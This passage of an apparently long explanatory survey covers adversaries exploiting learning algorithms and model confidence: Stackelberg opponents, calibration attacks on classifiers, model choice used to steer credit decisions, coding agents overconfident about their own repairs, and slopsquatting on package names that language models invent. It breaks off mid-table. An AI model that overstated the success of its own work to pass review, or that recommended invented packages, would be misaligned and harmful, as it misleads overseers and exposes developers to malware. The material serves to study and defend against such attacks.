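A learner therefore needs low swap regret to be safe against every possible opponent. A learner that knows its opponent's payoffs may not need it, because the theorem relies on a constructed game whose payoffs a real opponent may not have.

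### When the limit gives little protection

The Stackelberg value can itself be very good for the opponent. In the broker game, when a quarter of the applicants are bad, the broker earns 0.4 per round and the lender earns nothing. If the broker sent only good applicants, the lender would earn 1 per round.

Better learning does not solve this. Deng and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, an opponent can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. If 24% of applicants are bad, for example, approving earns the lender 0.04 on average, so a lender with low regret will approve almost everybody, and the broker earns about 0.39 per round. To do better, the lender has to change the payoffs. If it charged the broker 0.9 for each default, the broker would earn only 0.1 from a bad applicant and would prefer to send good ones.

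Protection can also take many rounds. Hartline gives a game in which an opponent earns 1 if it plays Up while the learner plays Left, and nothing otherwise. The learner earns a small amount, such as 0.01, if it plays Right against Up, and nothing otherwise. Right is the best response whenever the opponent plays Up at all, so the opponent's Stackelberg value is zero. But the learner loses only 0.01 each time it plays Left against Up. With an average swap regret of 0.001, it could do so in a tenth of all rounds, and the opponent would earn an average of 0.1 per round.

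If the learner used an algorithm designed for payoffs of up to 1, it would need about 5.5 million rounds before the standard guarantee put its swap regret at 0.001 or below. The learner loses very little in this game, so the delay matters mainly to a decision-maker who also cares about what the opponent gains, such as a bank that wants to keep money away from fraudsters.

### When the learner has private information

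The limit can fail when the learner knows something the opponent doesn't, and this can hurt the learner. Mansour and colleagues describe a seller who offers an item in every round at a price of 0 or 1. The buyer values it at 1/4 or 1/2 with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. The buyer must decide whether to buy before seeing the price.

If the seller commits to charging a price of 1 in a quarter of the rounds, the average price is 1/4 and the buyer always buys. If it charges a price of 1 in half of the rounds, the average price is 1/2 and only the high-value buyer buys. Either way, the seller earns 1/4 per round, which is the Stackelberg value, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

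Suppose the buyer runs a separate learning algorithm for each of the two values, both with low swap regret. The seller charges 0 for the first 600 rounds and 1 for the remaining 600. When the value is 1/2, buying would have earned a total of 300 by round 600 and loses 0.5 per round after that, so the algorithm keeps buying until the end. When the value is 1/4, buying would have earned 150 and then loses 0.75 per round, so the algorithm stops after another 200 rounds. Each value occurs half the time, so the seller earns

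0.5 × 600 + 0.5 × 200 = 400.

This is a third more than the Stackelberg value. The paper gives 3/8 per round, but its payoffs imply 1/3. The seller changes the price over time so that the high-value buyer pays an average of 1/2 per item and the low-value buyer pays 1/4, which no fixed strategy could do.

Neither algorithm has any swap regret, because each broke even overall and could not have gained by never buying. The buyer can see the mistake only by looking at whole plans, which specify what to do for each value. In the last 400 rounds, the buyer's plan was to buy only when the value was 1/2. The price was always 1 in those rounds, so never buying in them would have saved the buyer 100 on average, which equals the seller's extra profit.

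Mansour and colleagues prove that a stronger condition, low polytope swap regret, restores the limit by considering swaps between whole plans. The number of plans grows quickly. With two actions, a buyer with two possible values has four plans, and one with ten has 1,024. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) report in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* that a related condition from later work, low profile swap regret, is both necessary and sufficient, and that efficient algorithms can achieve it.

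### When several learners face one opponent

Collina and colleagues show that learners who would each be safe alone can be exploited when they play together. In their example, two learners and an opponent each choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 for matching the opponent, and the opponent earns 1 when the learners disagree. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's algorithm. They see the same history, so they always have the same odds of choosing 1, but they draw their choices independently.

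The learners disagree most often, half the time, when those odds are even. The opponent can keep the odds nearly even by alternating between 0 and 1, which earns it close to 0.5 per round. If it tosses a fair coin instead, chance will sometimes produce more of one number than the other. Both learners then lean the same way and agree more often, so the opponent earns less. A biased coin would also make them lean the same way.

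In this paper, an opponent exploits the learners if it earns more by varying its play than it could with any fixed odds. Such an opponent need not earn more than the Stackelberg value, and the proof guarantees it an advantage of only about 0.00001 per round. The example shows that separate guarantees do not imply a joint one, but it gives little indication of how much real learners could lose.

The learners could solve the problem by sharing secret random numbers and acting as a single player. Two competing lenders may not trust each other enough to do this, and regulations may restrict what they can share. Collina and colleagues therefore designed algorithms that remove the opponent's advantage while each learner still makes its own random draws. The learners must know one another's payoffs, though not the opponent's. If one learner departs from the method in a way that harms the others,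 they can detect this from their payoffs and switch to an algorithm that protects them individually.

In every round, these algorithms compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. No one knows an efficient way to do this for general games. Collina and colleagues prove that efficient algorithms that gave several learners this protection in every game could also be used to compute approximate Nash equilibria efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

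## When the adversary alters the input to change the confidence

A credit model that estimates an applicant's risk of default at 40% predicts repayment, because repayment is the more likely outcome. A lender that approves only loans with a risk below 25% refuses the application. If the applicant can alter the application to lower the estimate to 10%, the model still predicts repayment, but the lender now approves a loan on which it loses an average of 0.6.

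A calibration attack changes the model's confidence but not its answer, so accuracy stays the same. A firm that tracks only accuracy therefore won't notice the attack, though it may notice attacks that lower accuracy by changing the answer, for example by making a classifier mistake one traffic sign for another.

Tracking calibration as well only partly solves the problem. If an adversary alters 10 cases out of 10,000, the expected calibration error (ECE) changes by at most 0.002, however far the confidence in those cases moves. An attacker may even want the firm to notice the change. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* that a firm may withdraw a model whose calibration suddenly worsens, which is costly.

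### Four ways to distort confidence

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) studies four kinds of attack. An underconfidence attack lowers the model's confidence in its answers, and an overconfidence attack raises it. A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones. A random confidence attack moves the confidence in each case to a randomly chosen level.

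Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. It is 95% confident in 800 answers, of which 40 are wrong, and 70% confident in the other 200, of which 60 are wrong. The firm using the model sends every answer below 80% confidence to human reviewers, who correct any error they see. The table shows what happens if an attacker can change the confidence in every answer by any amount.

| Attack | Cases reviewed | Errors caught | Errors missed |
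|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 60 | 40 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Underconfidence | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| Random confidence | 600 | 60 | 40 |

The model is right 900 times in every row. Raising confidence hides the errors from the reviewers, while lowering it gives them five times as much work. If the reviewers only have time for 200 cases and choose them at random, they catch about 20 errors instead of 60. Maximum miscalibration does the most damage, but it requires the attacker to know which answers are wrong, as a fraudster usually does in their own case.

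### How far the attacks moved real models

Obadinma and colleagues attacked two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer, on three sets of images: CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 categories), Caltech-101 (everyday objects) and German traffic signs. In the main tests, the attacker could only submit images and read the model's output. The table shows the ECE for ResNet-50.

| Images | Accuracy | No attack | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum | Random |
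|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| Traffic signs | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |

The maximum miscalibration attack took an average of 73 to 183 queries per image. It was about as effective against the Vision Transformer, where it raised the ECE to between 0.415 and 0.616.

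In theory, this attack could go further. If there are K possible answers and the model's accuracy is q, the attacker would ideally lower the confidence in every correct answer to 1/K and raise it to 100% in every wrong one. The ECE would then be

q × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K,

or about 0.99 for CIFAR-100. The real attacks stopped short of this because they ran for a limited number of steps.

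In the table, the overconfidence attack lowered the ECE in four of the six tests across both models. These models were right most of the time, so raising their confidence often brought it closer to their accuracy. The attack would still hide errors from a review system. On CIFAR-100, it raised ResNet-50's average confidence to 99.6%, so at most about 4% of images could have had a confidence below 90%. Since the model misclassified 11.9% of the images, a firm that reviewed only images with confidence below 90% would have missed at least about two-thirds of the errors. Someone who monitors only the ECE can therefore overlook this attack.

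Lowering confidence is easier than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images that started at about 90% confidence, lowering it by 10 points took an average of 9 queries with ResNet-50 and 20 with the Vision Transformer. Raising it took 37 and 884 queries, respectively.

A firm can make these attacks harder by limiting how often someone can submit nearly identical inputs. But an attacker may be able to develop the altered inputs on a different model. Images altered to lower the Vision Transformer's confidence also raised the ECE of ResNet-50 from 0.051 to 0.104. When the attacker had full access to the Vision Transformer, ResNet-50's ECE rose to nearly four times its original value.

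Software that looks for altered images is less reliable against calibration attacks. On CIFAR-100, one detector correctly classified 98% of images when the attack changed the answer, but only 65.5% when it lowered confidence and 50.5%, about chance, when it raised confidence. Detection worked much better on traffic signs when the attacker had full access to the model, and two of the three detectors were more than 90% accurate.

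### Whether calibrating on ordinary data helps

Obadinma and colleagues then ran the maximum miscalibration attack against models with various defences. Each cell in the table shows ResNet-50's ECE before and after the attack.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 → 0.606 | 0.035 → 0.397 | 0.019 → 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 → 0.643 | 0.014 → 0.347 | 0.019 → 0.396 |
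| Spline recalibration | 0.020 → 0.681 | 0.019 → 0.104 | 0.018 → 0.129 |
| Adversarial training | 0.035 → 0.431 | 0.038 → 0.079 | 0.017 → 0.160 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.048 → 0.504 | 0.017 → 0.264 | 0.020 → 0.324 |
| Output filter (AAA) | 0.038 → 0.225 | 0.061 → 0.100 | 0.023 → 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 0.051 → 0.218 | 0.026 → 0.065 | 0.019 → 0.097 |

Calibrating on ordinary data gives little reliable protection when an adversary can alter the inputs. Temperature scaling, a standard method that adjusts all confidences with a single number, left the ECE after the attack about as high as with no defence. Spline recalibration, which fits a flexible curve, reduced the damage on two image datasets, but on CIFAR-100 it had the lowest ECE of all before the attack and the highest after it.

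Recalibration fails here, as it does against a broker who selects cases, because the inputs no longer come from the population on which the model was calibrated. If an attacker raises the model's confidence in many wrong answers to 95%, the share of correct answers at that level falls, but the recalibrated model still assigns them 95%. The correction uses only the confidence, so it cannot separate the altered images from the ordinary ones.

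Adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered images, helped more but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 88% to 79%. Three publicly available models built to resist attacks had ECEs of only 0.21 to 0.25 after the attack, but their ECEs were already 0.14 to 0.19 before it, and their accuracy was below 70%.

Emde and colleagues found a similar trade-off. By changing each colour value in an image by less than 1% of its range, they raised a standard classifier's calibration error on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 0.037 to 0.472. Their strongest attack of that size on an adversarially trained classifier raised the error only from 0.090 to 0.135. But on the smaller CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained classifier's error was 0.207 without any attack, higher than the standard classifier's error under the strongest attack (0.188).

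Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed for these attacks, had the lowest ECE after the attack on two of the three sets. It raises low confidences into a narrower, higher range, on the assumption that an accurate model should usually be confident. This reduces the ECE but may not help reviewers. In the example with 1,000 questions, stating 90% for every answer would keep the ECE at zero under all four attacks, but reviewers could not tell which cases to check. A firm should therefore test a defence by counting how many errors still reach its reviewers.

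### Attacks through a network of links

A payment firm may use a graph neural network, which classifies each account using its own features and those of the accounts it deals with. An adversary can then change the model's confidence by changing who they deal with. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraudster who transacts with trusted accounts to make the model more confident that the fraudster is honest. Another fraudster transacts with a mixture of honest and fraudulent accounts, which lowers the fraud score from 99% to 60%. The model still classifies the account as fraudulent, but the firm may have to pay someone to review it instead of blocking it automatically.

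Dang and colleagues tested underconfidence attacks on networks such as scientific papers linked by citations, not on payment data. Their attacker knew the model completely but could change only the target's own links. Over 100 targets, the attack lowered confidence by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 29 for an adaptation of Obadinma and colleagues' method. Changing the target's links at random lowered it by 24 points, which suggests that an attacker can cause much of the drop without knowing the model.

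The table shows the ECE before and after the attack for temperature scaling and for DCGC, which calibrates a model by adjusting the weight of each link.

| Citation network | Temperature scaling | DCGC |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.045 → 0.089 | 0.047 → 0.028 |
| CoraML | 0.016 → 0.069 | 0.018 → 0.030 |
| Citeseer | 0.047 → 0.100 | 0.054 → 0.058 |
| PubMed | 0.055 → 0.135 | 0.055 → 0.065 |

Again, calibration on ordinary data did not protect the model by itself. Collecting more of that data did not help temperature scaling, whereas DCGC became more robust. This result is promising because DCGC changes how the model uses the links that the attacker manipulates. A firm should still test DCGC against an attacker who knows about the defence.

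Dang and colleagues also argue that more accurate models are more vulnerable to both kinds of attack. This is true of underconfidence attacks, because if an attacker lowers every confidence to 1/K, the ECE is the accuracy minus 1/K, which is higher for a more accurate model. Overconfidence attacks have the opposite pattern. When an attacker raises every confidence to 100%, the ECE is the share of wrong answers, which shrinks as accuracy improves. The formula Dang and colleagues use for this case cannot be right, because it gives an error of 0.9 to a ten-class model that is always correct and always 100% confident, although such a model is perfectly calibrated.

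### What certified calibration guarantees

A defence that stops known attacks may fail against a new one. Emde and colleagues instead look for a limit on the calibration error that holds for every change to the input up to a given size.

The method builds on an existing technique that runs the model on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and combines the results. For each image, this gives a limit on the size of a change within which the answer provably stays the same. It also gives the lowest and highest confidence that a change within that limit could produce.

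From these two confidences they calculate the worst possible Brier score (the mean squared error). The attacker does most harm by lowering confidence in every correct answer and raising it in every wrong one, so the worst score is the average of

(1 − lowest confidence)² for correct answers and (highest confidence)² for wrong ones.

Suppose a model is 80% confident in an answer, and an attacker could alter the input to move that confidence anywhere between 60% and 95%. If the answer is correct, lowering the confidence to 60% would raise the squared error from 0.04 to 0.16. If it is wrong, raising the confidence to 95% would raise the error from 0.64 to about 0.90.

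The worst ECE is harder to find, because errors within a band of confidence can cancel. If an attack moves one correct and one wrong answer to 50% confidence, they look perfectly calibrated together. Emde and colleagues therefore search numerically for the combination of confidences that maximizes the ECE. The search may miss the worst combination, so its result is an estimate, while the limit on the Brier score is guaranteed.

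The table gives their results for CIFAR-10. Each colour value is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. A change of size 1 could alter every value in one of these small images by about 1.8% of its range.

| Largest change covered | Answers provably correct | Worst ECE, adversarial training | Worst ECE, best calibration training |
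|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.271 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.413 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.471 |

The last column shows results after further training on images altered to damage calibration. This training helped most with larger alterations, though on ImageNet it changed the results by only 1% to 2%.

A worst-case ECE of 0.10 is useful, but it covers only tiny changes. For changes of size 1, the worst-case ECE is too high to tell us much about the confidence scores, and the method can guarantee a correct answer for little more than a third of the images. The calibration figures also leave out any image whose answer the method cannot guarantee. The method also takes a lot of computation, since Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

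These certificates suit images and other inputs that an attacker changes slightly in many places. They are less suitable for loan applications, where an applicant can change one field completely by stating a false income. The lender would do better to verify the income.

### Choosing a model to get the desired answer

The adversary may also work for the institution that uses the model. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows how an institution could secretly lower a model's confidence for selected groups while keeping accuracy high, then cite the model's uncertainty as the reason for turning those people away. The paper proposes a cryptographic audit that lets an outsider verify the model's calibration error without seeing the model. The audit can reveal that the model is miscalibrated but not whether anyone intended it.

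An institution can also influence individual decisions without creating any calibration error. Suppose two models are equally accurate and equally well calibrated, but one gives an applicant a 24% risk of default and the other 26%. If loans go only to applicants with a risk below 25%, whoever chooses the model decides whether this applicant gets one.

The choice of calibration method adds to this freedom. In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, Cavus (2026) trained up to 20 models on each of nine public credit-risk portfolios and kept those that ranked applicants nearly as well as the best one. Cavus then applied three common recalibration methods and measured how often the models' decisions differed from the best model's.

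Recalibration reduced both the calibration error and the disagreement in five portfolios. It increased both measures in two small portfolios, with 1,000 and 1,319 records, where the models were already well calibrated. The study does not place the other two portfolios in either group. The small portfolios probably did worse because they left only about 200 to 260 cases for fitting the correction, so the more flexible methods fitted chance patterns. A lender with little data should therefore check on separate cases that recalibration helps before using it.

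Cavus argues that an interested party could exploit such differences but does not test the claim. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Adversarial Multiplicity*. They trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models on each of four datasets, varying the type of model, its settings, the data preparation and the calibration method. They counted the people whose decision they could reverse by picking a model with a Brier score within 1% of the best model's.

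They could reverse the decision for 12.8% of applicants in a dataset of home-equity loans and, using only 26 models, for 48.5% in a small German credit dataset. When the models also had to pass checks on ranking, calibration and fairness between groups, the shares fell to 9.3% and 35.0%. The experiment shows that steering decisions is possible, but not how much of it depends on the calibration method, because many other choices varied too.

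Checking calibration made manipulation harder in the German data. Without the check, the share of reversible decisions rose by 9.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed in the other datasets. Cavus wrongly reports this result as evidence that a calibration check makes manipulation easier.

An auditor who receives the code and data for the chosen model will find nothing wrong, because that code and data do produce the model. Chou and colleagues recommend that anyone producing a one-off analysis, such as evidence for a court, commit in advance to how they will search for a model. A lender that updates its model regularly should keep dated versions, so that it can judge a disputed decision by the model in use at the time.

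Repairing disagreements between models afterwards is less reliable. Chou and colleagues tested an algorithm that finds cases where two models disagree and uses observed outcomes to correct the less accurate one. When they chose the second model to reverse the decision on a particular applicant, both corrected models gave the reversed decision for 6.5% of home-equity applicants and 41.9% of German applicants. With a randomly chosen second model, the shares were 1.1% and 19.9%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because many of the randomly chosen models already agreed with the original decision.

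### Whether publishing calibrated scores helps attackers

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* warns that calibrated scores could help attackers with inputs close to the boundary between two decisions, where a small change is most likely to succeed. The paper does not test this possibility. A test would compare how often attackers succeed with calibrated scores, uncalibrated scores and no scores.

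The attacks on image classifiers show that access to confidence scores helps an attacker, but not that better calibration makes the scores more useful. For yes-or-no questions, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of cases by confidence, so it reveals nothing new about which are the weakest. The concern is more plausible for the language models in that paper. Before further training, they gave over 94% of their sampled answers a probability above 99%, so their scores revealed little about which answers were doubtful. Training them for better calibration spread the scores out.

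The paper recommends using the scores only internally, for example to decide which cases need human review, but acknowledges that this does not remove all the risk. An attacker may still be able to tell from a delay that a case has gone to a reviewer. Keeping the scores secret also prevents customers and outside researchers from checking their calibration.

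## Language models that are confidently wrong in predictable ways

An adversary can often profit from a language model without altering its input. Language models answer some ordinary requests wrongly with high confidence, and they repeat many of these errors to different users. Anyone can collect the errors by asking questions, then wait for other people to act on them.

### How a language model expresses confidence

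A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the model is used as a content filter that outputs "safe" or "unsafe", a program can read the probability of that word and send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. A user can also ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, which works for longer tasks where no single word decides the answer. Or the user can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, but this takes several times as much computation.

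Most people don't see these figures, only that the model answered instead of declining, and they may take that as a sign that it knows. Software often acts on answers without considering the model's confidence either. If a coding assistant writes and runs a command to install a package, the command works the same way however doubtful the package name was.

### Agents that overestimate their own work

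Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how well agents estimate the probability that a software repair will succeed. Agents built on three language models attempted 100 tasks, which required changes to about four files on average. Other agents built on the same models estimated the probability of success, either before the attempt or after reading the finished code. In one version, the reviewing agent was told to look for bugs before estimating. None of the estimating agents could see the test results that decided whether an attempt succeeded.

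| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before the attempt | After reading the code | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

This comparison of stated probabilities with actual results measures calibration, and every average in the table is far too high. The estimates also barely separated successful attempts from failed ones. Agents that had read the finished code gave a successful attempt a higher estimate than a failed one only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Estimates made before the attempt did slightly better, perhaps because plausible-looking code reassured the agents that read it, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

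Suppose a company automatically accepts any code that the reviewing agent gives at least a 70% chance of being correct. Across the three models, 72% of failed attempts reached that level under ordinary review, and 45% did when the reviewer looked for bugs. The bug search more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. A contractor paid for each accepted repair could collect fees for a lot of code that doesn't work. The failed attempts in the study weren't designed to fool the reviewer, and a contractor who learned what raises its confidence could probably get more of them accepted.

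A standard recalibration lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.01, compared with 0.42 for ordinary review and 0.30 for the bug search. An ECE this low would be lucky on 100 new tasks, so the figure may be too optimistic. As with the weak credit model, recalibration also doesn't make the estimates any better at separating successes from failures. Stating 35% for every task would have given a mean squared error of 0.23, lower than the 0.40 of ordinary review and the 0.31 of the bug search. The company would mostly learn from the recalibrated reviewer that the agent solves about a third of its tasks, which is useful but doesn't help much in deciding which repairs to accept.

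A second opinion from another model may not help either. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the attempt about whether the agent would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Watching the agent work also gave little warning of failure. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the attempts to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three-quarters. As it fell, it passed the true success rate, so at some point it would have looked almost perfectly calibrated. But the estimates fell by similar amounts whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

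Newer models have since replaced these three, but ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was similarly overconfident in Khaitan and colleagues' August 2026 test on open conjectures.

### Why rewarding correct answers leaves models overconfident

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* examines how training affects token probabilities. The researchers trained three small Qwen3 models to answer multiple-choice commonsense questions and to judge whether prompts were safe. Supervised training taught the models to assign a high probability to the correct answers. Reinforcement learning let the models write out their reasoning first, then gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer earns the same reward at 51% confidence as at 99%, so this reward does not teach the model to express doubt.

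The table shows the results for the largest of the three models, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Accuracy, commonsense | ECE, commonsense | Accuracy, safety | ECE, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 0.168 | 81.8% | 0.173 |
| Supervised | 81.3% | 0.060 | 88.1% | 0.039 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 0.148 | 88.8% | 0.107 |
| Calibration-aware reinforcement learning | 82.4% | 0.106 | 88.5% | 0.071 |

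Reinforcement learning lowered the ECE mainly by making the model right more often. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate. On the commonsense questions, this model's error rate was 16.2%, close to its measured ECE of 0.148.

The researchers then tested what the probability of the final answer represents. They took questions that a model had answered with near certainty and replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, and again gave it a probability close to 100%. The probability therefore shows how clearly the reasoning leads to the answer, even when the reasoning is wrong. A program that treats this probability as the chance of a correct answer will send too few cases to human reviewers.

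The calibration-aware version of the training pushes the probability of the final answer towards 100% if the answer is correct, and towards an even split between the options if it is wrong, which is 50% when there are two. This lowered the ECE by 3 to 8 percentage points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy usually changed little, but on one set of commonsense questions the two larger models lost 1.4 and 2.7 points.

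This target still leaves some overconfidence. Suppose a model is right on 60% of a group of yes-or-no questions and cannot tell which ones. The training pushes its probability towards

0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%,

which is 20 points too high. A firm using such a model should therefore still recalibrate its probabilities on separate cases. Supervised training usually gave better calibration than the new method, at some cost in accuracy.

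### What a hallucination rate measures

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them difficult factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer correctly. On 1 November 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

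Other organisations also publish hallucination rates and may define them differently. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% at first and 2% later the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10 / 40 = 25%, although only 10% of its responses are wrong. A buyer comparing models on hallucination rate needs to check that the figures come from the same test.

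A model's hallucination rate does not show how well calibrated it is. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions, states 80% confidence each time and gets 720 right. It is perfectly calibrated on those answers, but its hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong and unanswered questions, is 180 / (180 + 100) = 64%. Another model answers 500 of the 1,000 questions, states 60% confidence each time and gets 490 right. Its hallucination rate is 10 / (10 + 500) = 2%, although its stated confidence is 38 points too low.

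How often a model guesses depends partly on how its developers score it. Artificial Analysis (2025) notes that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage models to attempt every question. The main score on its own test runs from −100 to 100, adding a point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's score on average whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test came out in November 2025, and that the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a version without the questions that had become too easy.

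The most knowledgeable model is not always the safest to trust. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% correctly and about 5% wrongly. Someone who acts on every answer does better with Gemini 4 Carbon if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Well-calibrated confidence scores could change this comparison by showing the user which of Claude's answers to ignore, but the hallucination rate doesn't measure whether a model can provide such scores.

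### Package names that do not exist

Programmers usually rely on packages of existing code, which they install from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can upload a package for free, and neither registry reviews first uploads. When a language model recommends a package that does not exist, an attacker can register the name and fill the package with malicious code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

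The attacker asks models many programming questions, records the package names they invent and registers the most common ones. A developer who later asks a similar question may get the same name and install the attacker's package. The attacker only needs to know which mistakes the model repeats, and doesn't have to contact the developer or tamper with the model. *PackMonitor* (2026) notes that attackers can collect frequent names by monitoring popular models at scale.

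In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues checked 576,000 code samples from 16 models for invented package names. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of their package references and open-source models invented 21.7%, and the samples contained 205,474 different invented names. In April 2026, Churilov put the same questions to five models (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). They invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package references, and the one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no worse than the commercial ones.

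These error rates don't measure calibration or willingness to guess, though a model's willingness to answer affects them. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among the packages it mentioned, but the lowest share of responses with an invented name, because it refused or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

These errors are valuable to attackers because they repeat. Churilov found 2,282 different invented names. All five models produced 104 of them, which made up less than 5% of the names but 42% of the invented references (2,699 of 6,363). On average, each of the 104 appeared about once in 7,700 responses. At that rate, if developers asked a million similar questions, each would appear about 130 times and could reach users of several companies' models.

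Churilov estimates that collecting names on this scale costs roughly $1,160. An attacker cannot register all of them, because the registries block some names and reserve others for their owners. When Churilov disclosed an earlier version of the shared list, PyPI reported that outsiders could register 41 of the Python names. The security firm Socket found that they could register 12 of the 18 JavaScript names.

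### Whether attackers use the invented names

In November 2026, Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1%) had been registered in about six months. One package contained malware, which npm removed. Another was a declared name reservation, and a third was empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so some of those could also be malicious.

Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for those six months while the other names stayed unpublished, which allowed a test of whether publicity attracts attackers. Someone registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. This suggests that attackers did not rush to use the list, but the groups were so small that the study could reliably detect only an increase from 1% to at least about 10%.

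At least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the experiment. The registries had removed the packages, but the models still recommended them. Some of this malware may have been unrelated to language models, because more than half of the 104 shared names differ by one character from a real package and would also attract attackers who rely on typing errors. Churilov's data show that attackers have put malware under names that models suggest, but not that any developer installed it on a model's advice.

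### What confidence scores and registry checks can prevent

Checking that a package exists before installing it doesn't protect a developer once an attacker has registered the name, because the package then passes the check. The check catches only unregistered names, and trying to install one of those would fail anyway, losing the developer a few minutes.

*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) combines an existence check with a classifier that looks at ten features of a package's name and registry data. Half of the names the system flagged were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so an existence check alone would have accepted them. In tests on 300 prompts, 76% of runs produced code without invented packages. A company can get stricter protection by allowing only packages it has reviewed, though developers then have to wait for approval of new ones.

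Attempts to train these errors away have the same weakness. One method uses the registry to label names as valid or invented during training. Churilov notes that an attacker who registers an invented name first would change its label to valid. Systems that check names as the model writes, such as *PackMonitor*, also need a trustworthy list of packages.

Calibrated confidence could help if it is the probability that a package is the one the code needs, not just that the package exists. An attacker can register a missing package but cannot make it the one the code needs, so a low probability that it is the right package remains a useful warning after the attack.

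Average calibration is not enough here because an attacker can select cases, as the loan broker did. If an assistant gives every package name a 95% chance of being correct and 5% of the names are wrong, the attacker can register some of the wrong names. The assistant needs to give those names lower confidence, which requires information that distinguishes them, such as the features in Raj and Sahu's classifier.

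When a malicious package could do great harm, a reviewed list is a better safeguard than a confidence score. If the right package is worth 1 unit to a developer and a malicious one does 1,000 units of harm, installing makes sense only if the risk of malware is below about 0.1%. In Churilov's data, one known case among 2,282 invented names gives a risk of about 0.04% per name, so a developer relying on a forecast calibrated on that history would install the package. But that history stops being relevant as soon as an attacker registers the name. A confidence score is more useful for deciding which new packages a person should examine first.

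### What an informed counterpart could win

None of these measurements involves a model betting, trading or negotiating against someone, but the software-repair results can be used to estimate roughly how much a model would lose by betting on its own predictions. Suppose an agent built on GPT-5.2-Codex offers bets of 1 unit on each repair at its stated probability. For simplicity, assume this is always 73%, its average estimate after reading the code, while the true success rate is 35%. Recalibration would change its estimate to 35%.

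| What the counterpart knows | Average gain per bet at 73% | At 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the agent is overconfident | 0.38 | 0 |
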